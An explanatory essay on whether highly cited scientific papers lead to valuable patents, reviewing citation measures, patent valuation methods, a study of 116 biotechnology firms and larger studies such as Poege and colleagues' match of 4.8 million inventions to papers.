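# Do Highly Cited Papers Lead to Valuable Inventions? Evidence from Biotechnology and AI Safety

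## What do citations and patents measure?

Companies that do scientific research publish some of it as papers and protect some of it with patents. Anyone may read a paper and build on it, but a patent gives its owner the right, for a limited time, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Economists have argued for decades about whether the research that other scientists most admire also yields the inventions that investors, customers and rival firms value most. A newer form of the question arises in artificial intelligence, where companies publish safety research and separately decide which safeguards to apply to the models they release.

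The biotechnology firm Genex invented a binding molecule built from a single protein chain. The journal *Science* published the research behind it in 1988, and more than 1,300 later works have cited that paper. The US patent office granted Genex a patent on the invention on August 7, 1990, and over the next three days the firm's shares rose 67% more than the market. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) recounts the case and adds that 775 later patents cited the Genex patent. But a 2003 study of 116 biotechnology firms by Michelle Gittelman and Bruce Kogut found no general rule that highly cited papers lead to valuable inventions.

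### Who adds a citation, and why

A *paper citation* is a reference to a scientific paper in a later scientific paper. Citation counts are the usual measure of scientific esteem, but authors choose what to cite. *Measuring knowledge spillovers* (Nelson, 2009) reviews the known problems: authors cite some work for political reasons, cite other work to call it wrong, and leave out much of what they used. One pair of sociologists found that authors cited only about 30% of the work whose influence was evident in their text. Citations also don't record conversation or practical know-how. Citation counts can still distinguish a widely used paper with 1,300 citations from an ignored one, but we can't infer much from the difference between 40 citations and 50.

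A *patent citation* is a reference to a patent in a later patent. To win a patent, an applicant has to show that the invention is new and not obvious in light of earlier work, which lawyers call the prior art. American applicants have a legal duty to disclose the relevant prior art they know about, and their attorneys often add references. An examiner at the patent office then runs a separate search and adds more. In *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents*, Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat (2009) examined every US patent from 2001 to 2003 and found that examiners had added 63% of the citations on the average patent, and all of the citations on 40% of patents. So a patent citation often records an examiner's opinion that two inventions are close, and the later inventor may never have heard of the earlier invention.

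The applicant's own references are also hard to interpret, because the law creates conflicting incentives. A court can refuse to enforce a patent whose owner hid relevant prior art, which encourages applicants to submit long lists. But a firm that knew about a rival's patent and infringed it anyway pays higher damages, which discourages firms from searching for existing patents. Examiners seem to ignore almost everything that applicants submit, according to Cotropia and Sampat in *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?*

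Most studies count the references on a patent's front page, since patent offices release these as data. Inventors have more influence over the references in the body of the document, which describes how the invention works. *Beyond the front page* (Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues, 2025) estimates from a survey of patent attorneys that a reference in the text is 19 to 44% more likely to have come from the inventor than an applicant's reference on the front page. About three quarters of the in-text references in the study's data do not appear on the front page.

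Nelson found that patent citations missed most of the firms that used gene splicing, the technique for inserting foreign DNA into an organism that helped to found the biotechnology industry. Stanford University held the patents and required every firm that used the technique to buy a licence. It employed two people full time to find firms that had not, so its list of licensees is close to a register of commercial users. Of the 464 firms on the list, only 55 own a patent that cites the Stanford patents. Some of the others may have tried the technique and made nothing of it, but even among the 117 licensees that had sold products based on it, only 21 had a citing patent. Three of the ten licensees that paid Stanford the most had none.

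This was a single invention, and it was so fundamental that later inventors may not have thought to cite it. Citations probably miss a smaller share of users for other inventions. But undercounting still matters for any study of this kind, because a firm can use an idea and earn a great deal from it without citing it.

### Links from patents to papers

Patents cite scientific papers as well as other patents. A *patent-to-paper reference* is a scientific paper that a patent lists as relevant earlier work. Researchers use these references to connect the scientific record with the commercial one. In the largest study described here, *Science Quality and the Value of Inventions*, Poege, Harhoff and colleagues (2019) matched 4.8 million inventions to 43 million papers. About 950,000 of the inventions had at least one such reference. Poege and colleagues assume only that the paper contains information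 relevant to understanding or developing the technology, not that the inventor learned from it. This is a safer assumption given who adds references and why.

They then define the *science quality* of a patent as the number of paper citations that its most highly cited reference received in the three years after publication. A patent that refers to papers with 2, 15 and 240 such citations has a science quality of 240. The average would be about 86, but Poege and colleagues found that such averages predict a patent's later success less well than the count for the most highly cited paper does. The three-year limit stops a famous invention from raising the score of the paper behind it years later.

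Poege and colleagues count *patent families*, which group applications for the same invention. A firm that wants protection in the United States, Europe and Japan files three applications, and counting each one would treat a single invention as three. The definition of a family varies between databases. Poege and colleagues use the narrower definition, which groups closely matching applications. An extended definition also includes documents that are linked only indirectly, because each shares an original filing with a third document.

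### Four estimates of a patent's value

"Valuable" can mean three different things. *Technical influence* is the extent to which later inventors build on an invention. *Private value* is how much money the patent is worth to its owner. *Social benefit* is the total gain to everyone, including patients, customers and competitors, minus any losses.

A patent's technical influence, its value to its owner and its benefit to society can differ widely. In 2001 IBM received a patent on a system for reserving a place in the queue for an aeroplane's toilet. Later patents cited it 21 times, which put it in the top fifth for its year, yet IBM stopped paying to keep it and let it lapse. Kogan and colleagues point out that a minor technical advance can earn its owner a fortune if it keeps competitors out. Part of the owner's gain is then somebody else's loss, so private value overstates the benefit to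 society. For gene splicing, private value understates the benefit. Firms used the technique to make synthetic insulin, and the licence fees that Stanford collected don't measure what insulin is worth to people with diabetes. No common measure captures social benefit, but researchers have four ways to estimate technical influence and private value.

**Later patent citations** are the most common measure of an invention's value. Poege and colleagues count those received within five years of the invention's first filing. As IBM's patent illustrates, these citations mainly reflect technical influence, but researchers often use them to measure financial value.

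**Payment of renewal fees** is a more direct sign of a patent's financial value. To keep a US patent in force, a large firm must pay the patent office $2,150 after three and a half years, $4,040 after seven and a half and $8,280 after eleven and a half (USPTO, 2025). *Measuring the Commercial Potential of Science* (Masclans, Hasan and Cohen, 2024) therefore treats renewal as a sign that a firm still expects to profit from the invention. But renewal is a coarse measure, because a firm would pay these fees for a patent worth $20,000 as well as for one worth $200 million.

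**The share-price reaction** on the day of grant gives a figure in dollars for each patent. The US patent office issues patents on Tuesdays, so Kogan and colleagues took each firm's share return from Tuesday to Thursday, subtracted the return of the whole market, and used a statistical model to estimate how much of the remainder was due to the patent. The value of a patent is then

value = (estimated return due to the patent × market value of the firm) ÷ (0.44 × number of patents granted to the firm that day).

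The gain is divided by 0.44 because investors partly expected the patent. About 56% of applications succeed, so the share price already includes about 56% of the patent's value and rises by only the other 44% when the patent is granted. If a firm worth $1 billion gains 0.3% from a grant, the gain is $3 million and the implied value of the patent is $6.8 million. If the firm received two patents that Tuesday, each is valued at $3.4 million, even if one is worth more than the other.

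But share prices move for many other reasons. Kogan and colleagues estimate that the patent accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in returns around a grant. Because returns are so noisy, the model shrinks its estimates towards the middle. *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2024) shows that the method undervalues the best patents and overvalues the weakest, so it understates the gap between groups of patents, such as those that draw on science and those that do not. The method also leaves out every firm without publicly traded shares.

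**Surveys** collect direct estimates of a patent's value. In a large European survey, inventors estimated the lowest price at which the patent's owner would have sold it on the day of grant. The owner's price is the one that matters, but *Patent Value*, Gambardella's presentation on the survey, explains that finding the right manager for each of thousands of patents was impractical. When the researchers compared the answers of 354 French inventors and managers, the differences were small. Still, the answers are guesses about hypothetical sales, and inventors chose them from ten broad bands, from under €30,000 to over €300 million.

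In *The Value of European Patents*, Gambardella, Dietmar Harhoff and Bart Verspagen also used the survey to check whether citations track value. Patents with more citations did tend to be worth more, but citations and three other standard indicators together explained only 2.7% of the variation in patent value. Citations are therefore a reasonable rough guide to monetary value when comparing thousands of patents, but close to useless for judging any one patent.

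### Reading the statistics

Citation counts and patent values both have a *skewed distribution*, meaning that most are small and a few are enormous. If a firm's five patents receive 0, 1, 2, 4 and 93 citations, the mean is 20 and the median, the middle case, is 2. A firm's average can therefore depend on a single patent. In Kogan and colleagues' data on 1.8 million patents, the mean is 10.3 citations and the median is 5, and about 16% of patents have none. In the European survey, the mean value was above €3 million and the median was about a tenth of that.

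A *regression coefficient* is the difference in one quantity associated with a one-unit difference in another. Kogan and colleagues estimate that one more patent citation is associated with 0.1 to 3.2% more private value, depending on how they set up the comparison. For a patent worth $3 million, that is $3,000 to $96,000. The coefficient describes an association, so it does not mean that a firm could raise a patent's value by arranging for someone to cite it.

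An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. If the elasticity of patent citations with respect to science quality is 0.2, then 10% higher science quality goes with about 2% more patent citations. Percentages suit skewed data because an increase from 10 citations to 11 counts the same as an increase from 1,000 to 1,100.

A *control variable* is a factor that researchers hold constant so that it can't create a misleading pattern. For example, drug patents might refer to papers with 100 citations and receive 12 patent citations each, while machine-tool patents refer to papers with 10 citations and receive 4. The gap of eight patent citations could come entirely from differences between the two industries, but pooling the patents would make it look like an effect of better science. Controlling for the field means comparing drug patents with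 other drug patents. Poege and colleagues compare patents within the same technology field and filing year.

A *firm fixed effect* applies the same idea to companies by comparing each firm only with itself. Suppose one firm's two patents receive 20 and 24 citations and another firm's receive 2 and 6. Subtracting each firm's average, 22 and 4, turns both pairs into −2 and +2. This removes the first firm's general advantage, whether it came from money, reputation or good lawyers. If the patent with the better science is the +2 in both firms, that advantage cannot explain why it received more citations. The subtraction also removes the average difference between firms. A study with firm fixed effects can therefore show that a company's patents do better when they draw on better science, but not whether companies with more admired scientists own better patents than their rivals.

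## What did the study of 116 biotechnology firms find?

Biotechnology was a good industry for studying whether companies with more admired scientists own better patents, because its small firms did research much like a university's, published a good deal of it, and patented inventions they hoped to sell. In an earlier study, *Commercializing Knowledge*, Zucker, Darby and Armstrong (2002) found that biotechnology firms obtained more patents, and more highly cited ones, when their scientists wrote papers with "star" researchers, the most productive academics in the field. Papers written with other scientists at leading universities also helped, but less.

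Gittelman and Kogut (2003), in *Does Good Science Lead to Valuable Knowledge?*, compared citations to each firm's papers with citations to its patents. Paper citations measure other scientists' regard for a firm's research more directly than coauthorship with a star scientist does. Firms with more highly cited papers had patents that were cited less.

### What Gittelman and Kogut expected

Gittelman and Kogut borrowed their theory from evolution. Researchers produce many ideas, most of which lead nowhere. In *selection*, a community or a market picks some ideas to build on and drops the rest. Scientists select ideas by citing and extending papers, while inventors select technologies by developing them further. In biotechnology the same people often take part in both processes, because they belong to one *epistemic community*, a group that shares methods and standards for judging what counts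 as knowledge.

Suppose a firm's researchers have ten ideas. Other scientists might build on the two that explain the most about how a cell works, while other inventors build on the two that are easiest to turn into a drug or a diagnostic test. If these choices are unrelated, knowing which ideas became highly cited papers won't help predict which became influential patents.

The study examined four links between a firm's science and its patents:

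- whether firms that publish and collaborate more have more influential patents
- whether firms with more highly cited papers do
- whether patents that rely more on the scientific literature are more influential
- whether patents are more influential when their inventors also write scientific papers

Gittelman and Kogut predicted that they would find no evidence of the second link. They argued that a firm could need science, and employ people who were good at it, even if its best inventions did not come from its most admired papers.

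### The firms and the model

The study covered 116 American biotechnology firms, with nearly 7,000 papers from 1988 to 1994 and about 1,200 patents from 1992 to 1995, or roughly 60 papers and 10 patents per firm. Most of the papers came out before most of the patents, which is the right order for studying science as an input to invention.

The outcome was each patent's citation count, and the main predictor was the average number of citations to the firm's papers. Because that average is measured for each firm rather than each patent, it doesn't distinguish patents based on the firm's highly cited papers from patents unrelated to them. For the same reason, the comparison depends on differences among 116 firms, even though the data contain ten times as many patents.

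Citation counts can't fall below zero and most of them are small, so a straight line fits them badly. Gittelman and Kogut used a *count model*, which estimates the logarithm of the expected number of citations:

log(expected patent citations) = b × (average citations of the firm's papers) + the effects of the other variables.

Because of the logarithm, a one-unit rise in the predictor multiplies expected citations by exp(*b*), where *b* is the coefficient. A coefficient of 0.10 means about 10.5% more citations, and −0.10 means about 9.5% fewer.

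### More admired papers, less cited patents

The coefficient on the average citations of a firm's papers was −0.14, with a standard error of 0.04. To see how large this is, we can compare two firms that differ by one *standard deviation*, a common measure of the typical spread in a set of numbers. The standard deviation of the predictor was 1.12, so the calculation is

exp(−0.14 × 1.12) = exp(−0.157) ≈ 0.855.

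The firm with the more highly cited papers would get a little over 14% fewer citations per patent. If a patent at the other firm were expected to get 10 citations, an otherwise similar patent at this firm would be expected to get about 8.5.

The standard error shows how precise the estimate is. Adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives a range of −0.22 to −0.06 for the coefficient. The gap between the two firms could plausibly be as small as 7% or as large as 22%. The range excludes zero, so the prediction of no link was wrong, at least in this model.

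The correlation between paper citations and patent citations was positive until Gittelman and Kogut adjusted for the age of the patents. Older patents have had more time to collect citations. Suppose a firm with famous papers obtained patents in 1992 that have 9 citations each, and a firm with obscure papers obtained patents in 1995 that have 6 each. The first firm appears to have the better patents. But if the typical patent from 1992 has 10 citations and the typical one from 1995 has 5, the first firm's patents are below the norm for their year and the second firm's are above it.

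The main result appears only after adjusting for age, so it depends more on how the researchers set up the model than a result visible in the raw data would. The adjustment is clearly right, and nearly every study of patent citations makes it.

Gittelman and Kogut also estimated the model with firm fixed effects, which compare each firm only with itself. The coefficient was almost the same as before, at −0.15, but the standard error doubled to 0.08. The plausible range runs from −0.31 to just above zero, so a difference of one standard deviation corresponds to anything from 29% fewer citations to 1% more.

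The negative coefficient did not shrink towards zero when the model removed firms' permanent traits. It should have shrunk if the link came from a permanent trait of certain firms, such as having an academic founder who cared more about journals than products. But the estimate became too imprecise to rule out the original prediction of no link, because a firm with about ten patents over four years provides little data for comparison.

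### From highly cited papers to patents

Firm averages don't show which papers contributed to which patents, so Gittelman and Kogut ran a second test that started from individual papers. They built two matched samples of highly cited papers and control papers, then found the patents that referred to them.

In the first sample, 232 patents referred to the highly cited papers and 44 referred to the controls, a ratio of about five to one. In the second, the numbers were 194 and 58, a ratio of more than three to one. Inventors and patent examiners evidently paid attention to highly cited research.

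In the first sample, patents that drew on highly cited papers were themselves less influential than patents that drew on control papers. They received about 56% fewer citations, a statistically significant difference (count model coefficient −0.81). In the second sample, they received about 12% more citations, but the difference was not statistically significant (coefficient +0.11).

| Test | Coefficient | Statistically significant at 5%? |
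|---|---|---|
| Average citations of the firm's papers | −0.14 | Yes |
| The same, with firm fixed effects | −0.15 | No |
| Patents that refer to highly cited papers, first matched sample | −0.81 | Yes |
| Patents that refer to highly cited papers, second matched sample | +0.11 | No |

The two matched-sample estimates differ so much that neither deserves much confidence on its own. Each comparison includes only a few dozen control patents, and patent citations are so skewed that two or three very highly cited patents in a group of 44 could change the result a lot. The table best supports Gittelman and Kogut's modest initial claim that highly cited papers did not lead to more influential patents in these firms. The evidence that they led to less influential ones is weaker. Much larger studies have since contradicted both claims.

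In *Does Geography Matter for Science-Based Firms?*, Gittelman (2007) later examined whether firms used their own highly cited research. She analysed 5,143 papers that small biotechnology firms had published with collaborators. A paper's co-authors were about 1,500 miles apart on average, but many teams were local and many others were very far apart. Papers by distant teams received more citations from other scientists, but the firm's own patents were less likely to cite them. The same was true of papers whose authors had higher scientific standing.

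This finding concerns the use of research, not the value of the resulting inventions. It also suggests a mundane explanation for part of the 2003 result. If a firm tends to write its most admired papers with eminent people far away, it may have contributed only a small part of the work. It might have had little to patent, and few people on site who understood the research well enough to develop it. Such papers would raise the firm's average but do little for its inventions.

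### Scientists who also invent

The 2003 study did find two predictors of how often later patents cited a firm's patents. One was reliance on the scientific literature. Patents that drew on it more heavily were cited more. So the firms' inventions did benefit from science, even though having highly cited papers of their own did not seem to help.

The other was the presence of *bridging scientists*, who both write papers and are named as inventors on patents. Gittelman and Kogut matched the names on the firms' patents with the names on their papers and found that 57% of the inventors had also published, but only 6% of the authors had also invented. If both percentages count the same group of bridging scientists, there were between nine and ten authors for every inventor. Later patents cited a patent more often when a larger share of its inventors were also authors.

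Later evidence has supported this result more than the negative one. In *Not like the others*, Schaper, Arts and Veugelers studied 237,345 US biomedical patents granted to firms between 1980 and 2009. They matched the inventors with authors listed in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and counted each patent's citations over ten years. They compared patents in the same technology class and application year, with the same number of inventors, and from firms with similar patent holdings. Patents with at least one inventor who had published received about 15% more citations than patents with none. Schaper and colleagues note that this agrees with the finding from the 116 firms.

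The raw averages in their data can be misleading. Patents by inventors with a recent article in a top general journal, such as *Nature*, *Science* or *The Lancet*, received an average of 14.2 citations, while patents by inventors who had never published received 18.9. After the adjustments, the first group's patents had about 30% more citations than the second group's. Schaper and colleagues suggest that inventors who publish in these journals work in areas where firms file fewer patents, so there are fewer later patents to cite theirs.

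They then grouped the inventors by where and when they had published. The table gives the difference in citations between each group's patents and those of inventors with no papers, converted from the study's coefficients.

| Best publication record among the patent's inventors | Extra patent citations |
|---|---|
| Article in a top general journal in the past three years | 31% |
| Article in a top general journal, but longer ago | 24% |
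| Article in a leading specialist journal in the past three years | 21% |
| Article in a leading specialist journal, but longer ago | 15% |
| Articles only in other journals | 8% |

Schaper and colleagues found that inventors with papers in more prestigious journals had more highly cited patents, which suggests that good science and good invention don't generally conflict. They obtained similar results when they used the most cited articles in each field instead of the most prestigious journals. But they measured the publication records of the people who made the invention, while Gittelman and Kogut averaged over all of a firm's papers, and 94% of the people who wrote those papers were not inventors.

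Schaper and colleagues assessed how much a patent is worth to its owner using share-price estimates, renewal payments and the breadth of the patent's legal claims. Patents by inventors who had recently published a top article did better on all of these measures. Patents by other published inventors were worth about the same as patents by people who had never published. Having a published scientist on the team is therefore associated with more influence on later technology, but only the small group with recent top articles is associated with more private value. The share-price estimates cover only the 36% of patents that belong to firms listed on the US stock market.

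The published version of *Not like the others* (2025) adds that firms were more likely to develop these scientists' inventions further themselves. The advantage was especially large when the patenting firm employed the scientist directly, and in young biopharmaceutical firms that had grown beyond their early stage.

One likely reason it helps to have the same person do both the science and the inventing is that much scientific know-how never gets written down. Balzer and Benlahlou (2026), in *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks*, describe how gene splicing spread slowly at first because researchers had to learn it directly from people with experience. A firm could read every paper on the technique and still be unable to use it. An inventor who also does the science already has this knowledge, and may be better at judging which published results are solid enough to build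 on.

Differences in ability could also explain the link, since more capable people might write better papers and make better inventions without either activity helping the other. Schaper and colleagues' results held after they adjusted for the inventors' past patents, past papers and length of career, but such adjustments can't capture ability completely.

Balzer and Benlahlou tried to determine whether scientific and inventive output affect each other in a study of cancer researchers who both publish and patent. Productive researchers tend to choose each other as collaborators, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of having good colleagues with the effect of a researcher's own ability. They therefore predicted who would work together from background characteristics, such as belonging to the same institution. They used these predicted collaborations instead of the actual ones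 to isolate differences in output that did not come from researchers' choice of partners. They found that a researcher's scientific output raised their inventive output, but found no detectable effect in the other direction.

This supports the idea that doing science makes people better inventors. But the result depends on the assumption that the background characteristics affect output only through collaboration. Sharing an institution could easily matter in other ways, such as by giving both people access to the same equipment. The study is also about how productive researchers are, so it doesn't show whether the most admired scientists make the most valuable inventions.

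### Why firms still pay for admired science

It seems odd that these firms put so much effort into publishing if famous papers didn't lead to influential patents. Gittelman and Kogut's explanation is that a small research firm needs scientists, who belong to a community that rewards papers. The firm needs them to build up its knowledge, to bring together versatile scientists from inside and outside the company, and to choose which scientific ideas to turn into technology.

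Evidence from the job market fits this account. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and compared the offers each person received. Employers that let researchers pursue and publish their own work offered lower pay, so a firm that permits publication can hire the same scientist for less. The pattern appeared only when Stern compared offers to the same person. This may be because firms that encourage publishing also attract better scientists, who get higher offers everywhere.

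The preference is not universal. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering how they would trade pay against permission to publish. Some would hardly give up publishing for any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. Candidates from top institutions, and those who rated their own ability highly, wanted more pay in exchange for giving up publishing. They were also more expensive to hire even when the job allowed publishing, so letting them publish did not make them cheap to hire.

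A firm that wants bridging scientists of this kind may therefore have to let them publish. The resulting papers can be worth their cost even if none leads to an important patent, because they help the firm hire and keep people whose other work leads to one. This account is plausible, but the regressions on the 116 firms don't test it because they measure citations. A test would need to compare what the firms spent on publishable research with what they gained from the scientists it attracted.

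### Are the two logics in conflict?

Gittelman and Kogut concluded that important scientific ideas and influential patents follow "different and conflicting selection logics". *Different* and *conflicting* are separate claims that need separate evidence. If scientists and inventors merely select ideas by different standards, admired papers and influential patents should be unrelated, which was the original prediction. If the standards conflict, what makes an idea succeed with one group makes it less likely to succeed with the other, so the link should be negative.

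The main estimate is negative, so it fits the stronger claim. But Gittelman and Kogut did not predict this result, and they adopted the idea of a conflict afterward to explain it. Their data can't distinguish a conflict from other explanations. Eminent but distant co-authors could have raised the firms' paper citations without helping their inventions. Firms with strong science might also have patented more of their minor discoveries, which would lower their average citations per patent without affecting their best patents. And examiners add some patent citations, so a low count doesn't always mean that other inventors ignored an idea.

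The phrase caught on, and several later scholars described universities and companies as following opposed rules. In this view, academic scientists seek fundamental knowledge, choose their own projects, publish freely and work for the respect of their peers, while company scientists do applied work under managers, disclose little and help their employer profit. In *Conflicting Logics?*, Sauermann and Stephan (2013) list the 2003 study among the works that take this view, and compare the view with survey answers from more than 5,000 working scientists.

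The survey partly supported the "conflicting logics" view. Academic and company scientists did very different kinds of research and differed sharply in their use of patents. Some differences in working conditions and disclosure remained even between scientists who did the same kind of research, so companies' greater focus on applied work does not fully explain them. But company scientists also reported a great deal of freedom and published a substantial amount. Conditions also differed widely within each sector, between types of firm and between types of academic post. Sauermann and Stephan concluded that the "conflicting logics" view tends to overstate the contrast between the sectors.

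Their survey is more relevant to the later account than to the original study. The original study covered only companies, 116 of them, and Gittelman and Kogut placed the firms' scientists in a single community. They proposed a conflict over which ideas succeed, and a survey of working conditions can't settle that. A direct test would check, for individual ideas that a firm both published and patented, whether the features that lead scientists to cite an idea also put inventors off.

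## Do larger studies find that better science leads to more valuable patents?

Gittelman and Kogut compared only 116 firms, so a few unusual companies could have shaped their result. Poege and colleagues compared 4.8 million individual inventions. They found that patents referring to the most highly cited papers receive about twice as many patent citations as patents referring to the least cited ones. In their abstract, they call the first group "twice as valuable", which is accurate if value means citations. In monetary terms, the estimated difference ranges from almost nothing to a factor of three, depending on the measure and the patents compared.

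### Which papers do patents refer to?

Poege and colleagues ranked 43 million papers by the number of citations each received from other papers in its first three years, then checked which ones patents cite. Patents almost never cite papers in the bottom half of the ranking, which received no citations in those years. They cite about 40% of papers around the top 1%, more than 60% around the top 0.1% and about 80% in the top 0.01%. The average number of patents citing each paper rises even faster.

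| Rank of the paper by early citations | Average number of patents that refer to it |
|---|---|
| Bottom half | 0.04 |
| 50th to 70th percentile | 0.10 |
| 70th to 80th | 0.15 |
| 80th to 90th | 0.23 |
| 90th to 95th | 0.38 |
| 95th to 99th | 0.76 |
| 99th to 99.9th | 2.35 |
| 99.9th to 99.99th | 8.10 |
| Top 0.01% | 23.36 |

The bottom half contains over 21 million papers, and the top 0.01% only about 4,300. Multiplying each group's average by its size shows that the top 1% of papers account for about a fifth of patents' references to science, and papers outside the top 10% account for about half. So an outstanding paper is very likely to be cited in a patent, but much of the science that patents cite comes from ordinary papers.

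This helps to explain why studies that report a single correlation find a weak link. A *correlation* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González (2025), in *Linking Science and Industry*, studied 117,590 papers from six fields, including biochemistry, genetics and pharmacology. The correlation between a paper's scientific citations and the number of patents that refer to it was only 0.16, so scientific citations accounted for less than 3% of the variation in patent references.

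But they selected only papers that at least one patent had cited. Their figure therefore leaves out the difference between these papers and the far larger number that no patent had cited, which is where Poege and colleagues found the steep rise.

When Dorta-González and colleagues adjusted for other features of the papers, the link between citations and patents turned slightly negative, with 0.3 fewer patents for every thousand extra paper citations. One of those features was the number of readers on Mendeley, a program researchers use to organise their references. Readers and citations both measure researchers' interest in a paper, so holding the number of readers constant removes much of what citations measure. The negative result is therefore poor evidence that inventors avoid highly cited papers.

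Results for medicine are similar. *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* covers 17.1 million medical papers with at least one citation, of which about 964,000 appeared in a patent. The correlation between citations and appearances in patents was 0.248, which means citations account for about 6% of the variation in patent appearances. Papers that appeared in a patent took an average of 4.7 years to do so for the first time. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) found very little overlap between the papers most cited by other papers and those most cited by patents.

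Some research may attract more citations from patents but fewer from other papers. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (2026) compares biomedical papers related to artificial intelligence that cite patents, which few scientific papers do, with similar papers that do not. Those that cited patents received about 12% fewer citations from other papers but slightly more from later patents. The difference in patent citations disappeared when the analysis used the number of patents a paper cited instead of whether it cited any.

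All of these studies count how often patents cite a paper. *Discoverability matters* (2026) points out that these counts can't separate whether a paper is selected for a patent from how deeply the patent uses it. They also don't show whether the patents were valuable.

### How much better do the patents do?

Poege and colleagues scored each patent by the most highly cited paper it refers to. Matching a reference to the wrong paper would give the patent the wrong score, so they checked samples of 1,000 references from each patent office by hand. About 99% of the matches were correct, and the method found at least 92% of those possible. They also excluded literature reviews, which collect many citations but may be a poor guide to the quality of the science behind a patent.

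The table compares patents in the lowest and highest tenths by science quality with patents that cite no papers. The averages adjust for technology field and filing year.

| Average per patent | No paper | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations from US patents in five years | 5.1 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| Citations from European patents in five years | 0.95 | 0.75 | 2.08 |
| Share-price value, $ million | 13.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
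| Survey value, € million | 11.9 | 8.3 | 24.5 |

(The preprint that Poege and colleagues posted in April 2019 has 10.1 in place of 10.2, and several other figures changed slightly before publication.)

Patents in the lowest tenth did no better than patents with no link to science. Citing a paper seems to be a sign of an influential invention only if other scientists thought well of the paper.

The rise is steepest near the top. Poege and colleagues found that patents whose best paper ranked in the top 5% of its field and year received about 32% more citations than patents whose best paper ranked in the bottom 80%. The first group was also 4.8 percentage points more likely to be among the most cited 5% of patents in their own field and year, which is a large increase because the average patent's chance is only 5%.

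These figures still mix the effect of better science with other differences between patents. A patent with 50 references is more likely to cite a famous paper than a patent with two, and it may also differ in other ways. Poege and colleagues therefore adjusted for the number of references and inventors, then compared patents from the same applicant (the firm or university that filed them). The table gives the elasticities.

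| What the comparison holds constant | Patent citations | Share-price value | Survey value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field and filing year | 0.082 | 0.021 | 0.114 |
| Field, year and applicant | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.101* |
| Field, year, references and inventors | 0.037 | −0.047 | 0.089 |
| All of these | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.091* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level. The survey sample was small, so its last two rows use a shorter list of controls.

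An elasticity of 0.082 means that ten times the science quality is associated with about 21% more patent citations, since 10 to the power 0.082 is 1.21. Adding all the controls except the applicant lowers this to 9%, and adding the applicant lowers it to 6%. The link is then about two thirds smaller, but still positive.

The smallest figure may understate the effect of better science. Suppose a striking scientific result leads a firm to put eight inventors on a project instead of three, and the larger team produces a better invention. Comparing only teams of equal size would miss this benefit of the science. Poege and colleagues acknowledge that their stricter estimates may be too low for this reason. The adjustment for the number of references is easier to defend, because it removes the lottery-ticket effect.

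Papers and patents in a fast-growing area both attract many citations because so many people work on the subject, so fashion could also explain the result. If so, the result should weaken when patents are compared within narrower areas. Poege and colleagues divided technology into more than 600 classes and also adjusted for the paper's scientific field. When they added only these adjustments to the basic controls, the elasticity was 0.095, slightly higher than before. Fashions within a single class could still explain some of it.

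The link became slightly stronger when Poege and colleagues excluded patents that refer to the inventors' or the applicant's own papers, so the result doesn't come from a few brilliant people or organisations that do both the science and the inventing. The link also extends to patents that refer to no papers. Patents that only refer to another patent with excellent science behind it receive about as many citations as the average patent that refers to a paper directly. The link is stronger when the science is recent.

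The link between better science and more valuable patents is strongest for patents in chemistry and mechanical engineering, and weaker in electrical engineering and instruments. When papers are grouped by field, the link is stronger in chemistry and physics than in biology and medicine, though it is positive in every field.

The link grew slightly between 1985 and 2000 and then weakened substantially, especially for citations from US patents. Poege and colleagues offer no explanation. Their data include patents only up to 2012, so their average for the whole period probably overstates the link in recent years.

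The study can't establish that better science causes better inventions. Poege and colleagues suspect that companies search the literature for results with promising applications and pay little attention to citation counts. If so, scientists and companies often independently value the same papers.

### Are the patents worth more money?

When the study came out, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2019), where the authors worked, announced that patents based on often-cited papers were "of much higher commercial value". The share-price figures support this only modestly. Patents in the highest tenth were worth $16.7 million on average, a third more than the $12.5 million average for those in the lowest tenth. By comparison, the gap in patent citations was over 100%.

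The elasticities are even smaller for patent value estimated from share prices. Tenfold higher science quality is associated with 5% more value in the simplest comparison, 10% less after adjusting for references and inventors, and 1% more after also adjusting for the applicant.

The sign changes so easily because the share-price measure depends heavily on who owns the patent. It scales with the company's market value, so a giant firm's patents usually get high values whatever their merits. In Poege and colleagues' data, field and filing year account for about 11% of the variation in share-price value, and adding the applicant raises this to 89%. An estimate that ignores the applicant therefore reflects company size as much as patent quality, so the −0.047 deserves little weight. The two estimates that adjust for the applicant are both positive but tiny.

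Poege and colleagues think the measure suits their purpose badly. They make three objections:

- investors often know about an invention before the US grant, from earlier patent publications and from grants in other countries, so the share price already includes much of its value
- the reaction reflects only the additional value of the US patent, and the firm may hold others on the same invention
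- a patent can also reveal how capable the firm is, and the measure misses this information

Later work on pharmaceuticals supports the first objection. Dang, Motohashi and Zhao (2025), in *Patent Information Disclosure and Market Reactions*, studied 38,902 patents from 283 listed drug companies. US patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing, well before the grant. Share prices reacted nearly as strongly to this disclosure as to the grant. When scientists had also published the invention as a paper, share prices had already reacted noticeably to the paper.

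This matters for comparisons of science quality. If investors learn about an invention from a highly regarded paper, they may have little left to learn on the day of the grant, and the measure would then undervalue patents that build on such papers. Drug companies may be a special case, though, because one or two patents can protect a whole product and investors watch those patents closely. Kogan and colleagues, who covered all industries, found only a weak investor reaction when patent applications became public.

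The survey avoids these problems because it asked inventors directly for the price of the whole set of patents on their invention. It also found the largest difference. Patents in the highest tenth were worth €24.5 million on average, nearly three times the €8.3 million in the lowest tenth. But those averages come from only 227 and 349 patents, and the published standard errors imply that the €16 million gap could plausibly be anywhere from €5 million to €28 million. When patents are compared within the same applicant, the estimate hardly changes but is too imprecise to rule out zero. The inventors might also have overrated inventions that came from famous research.

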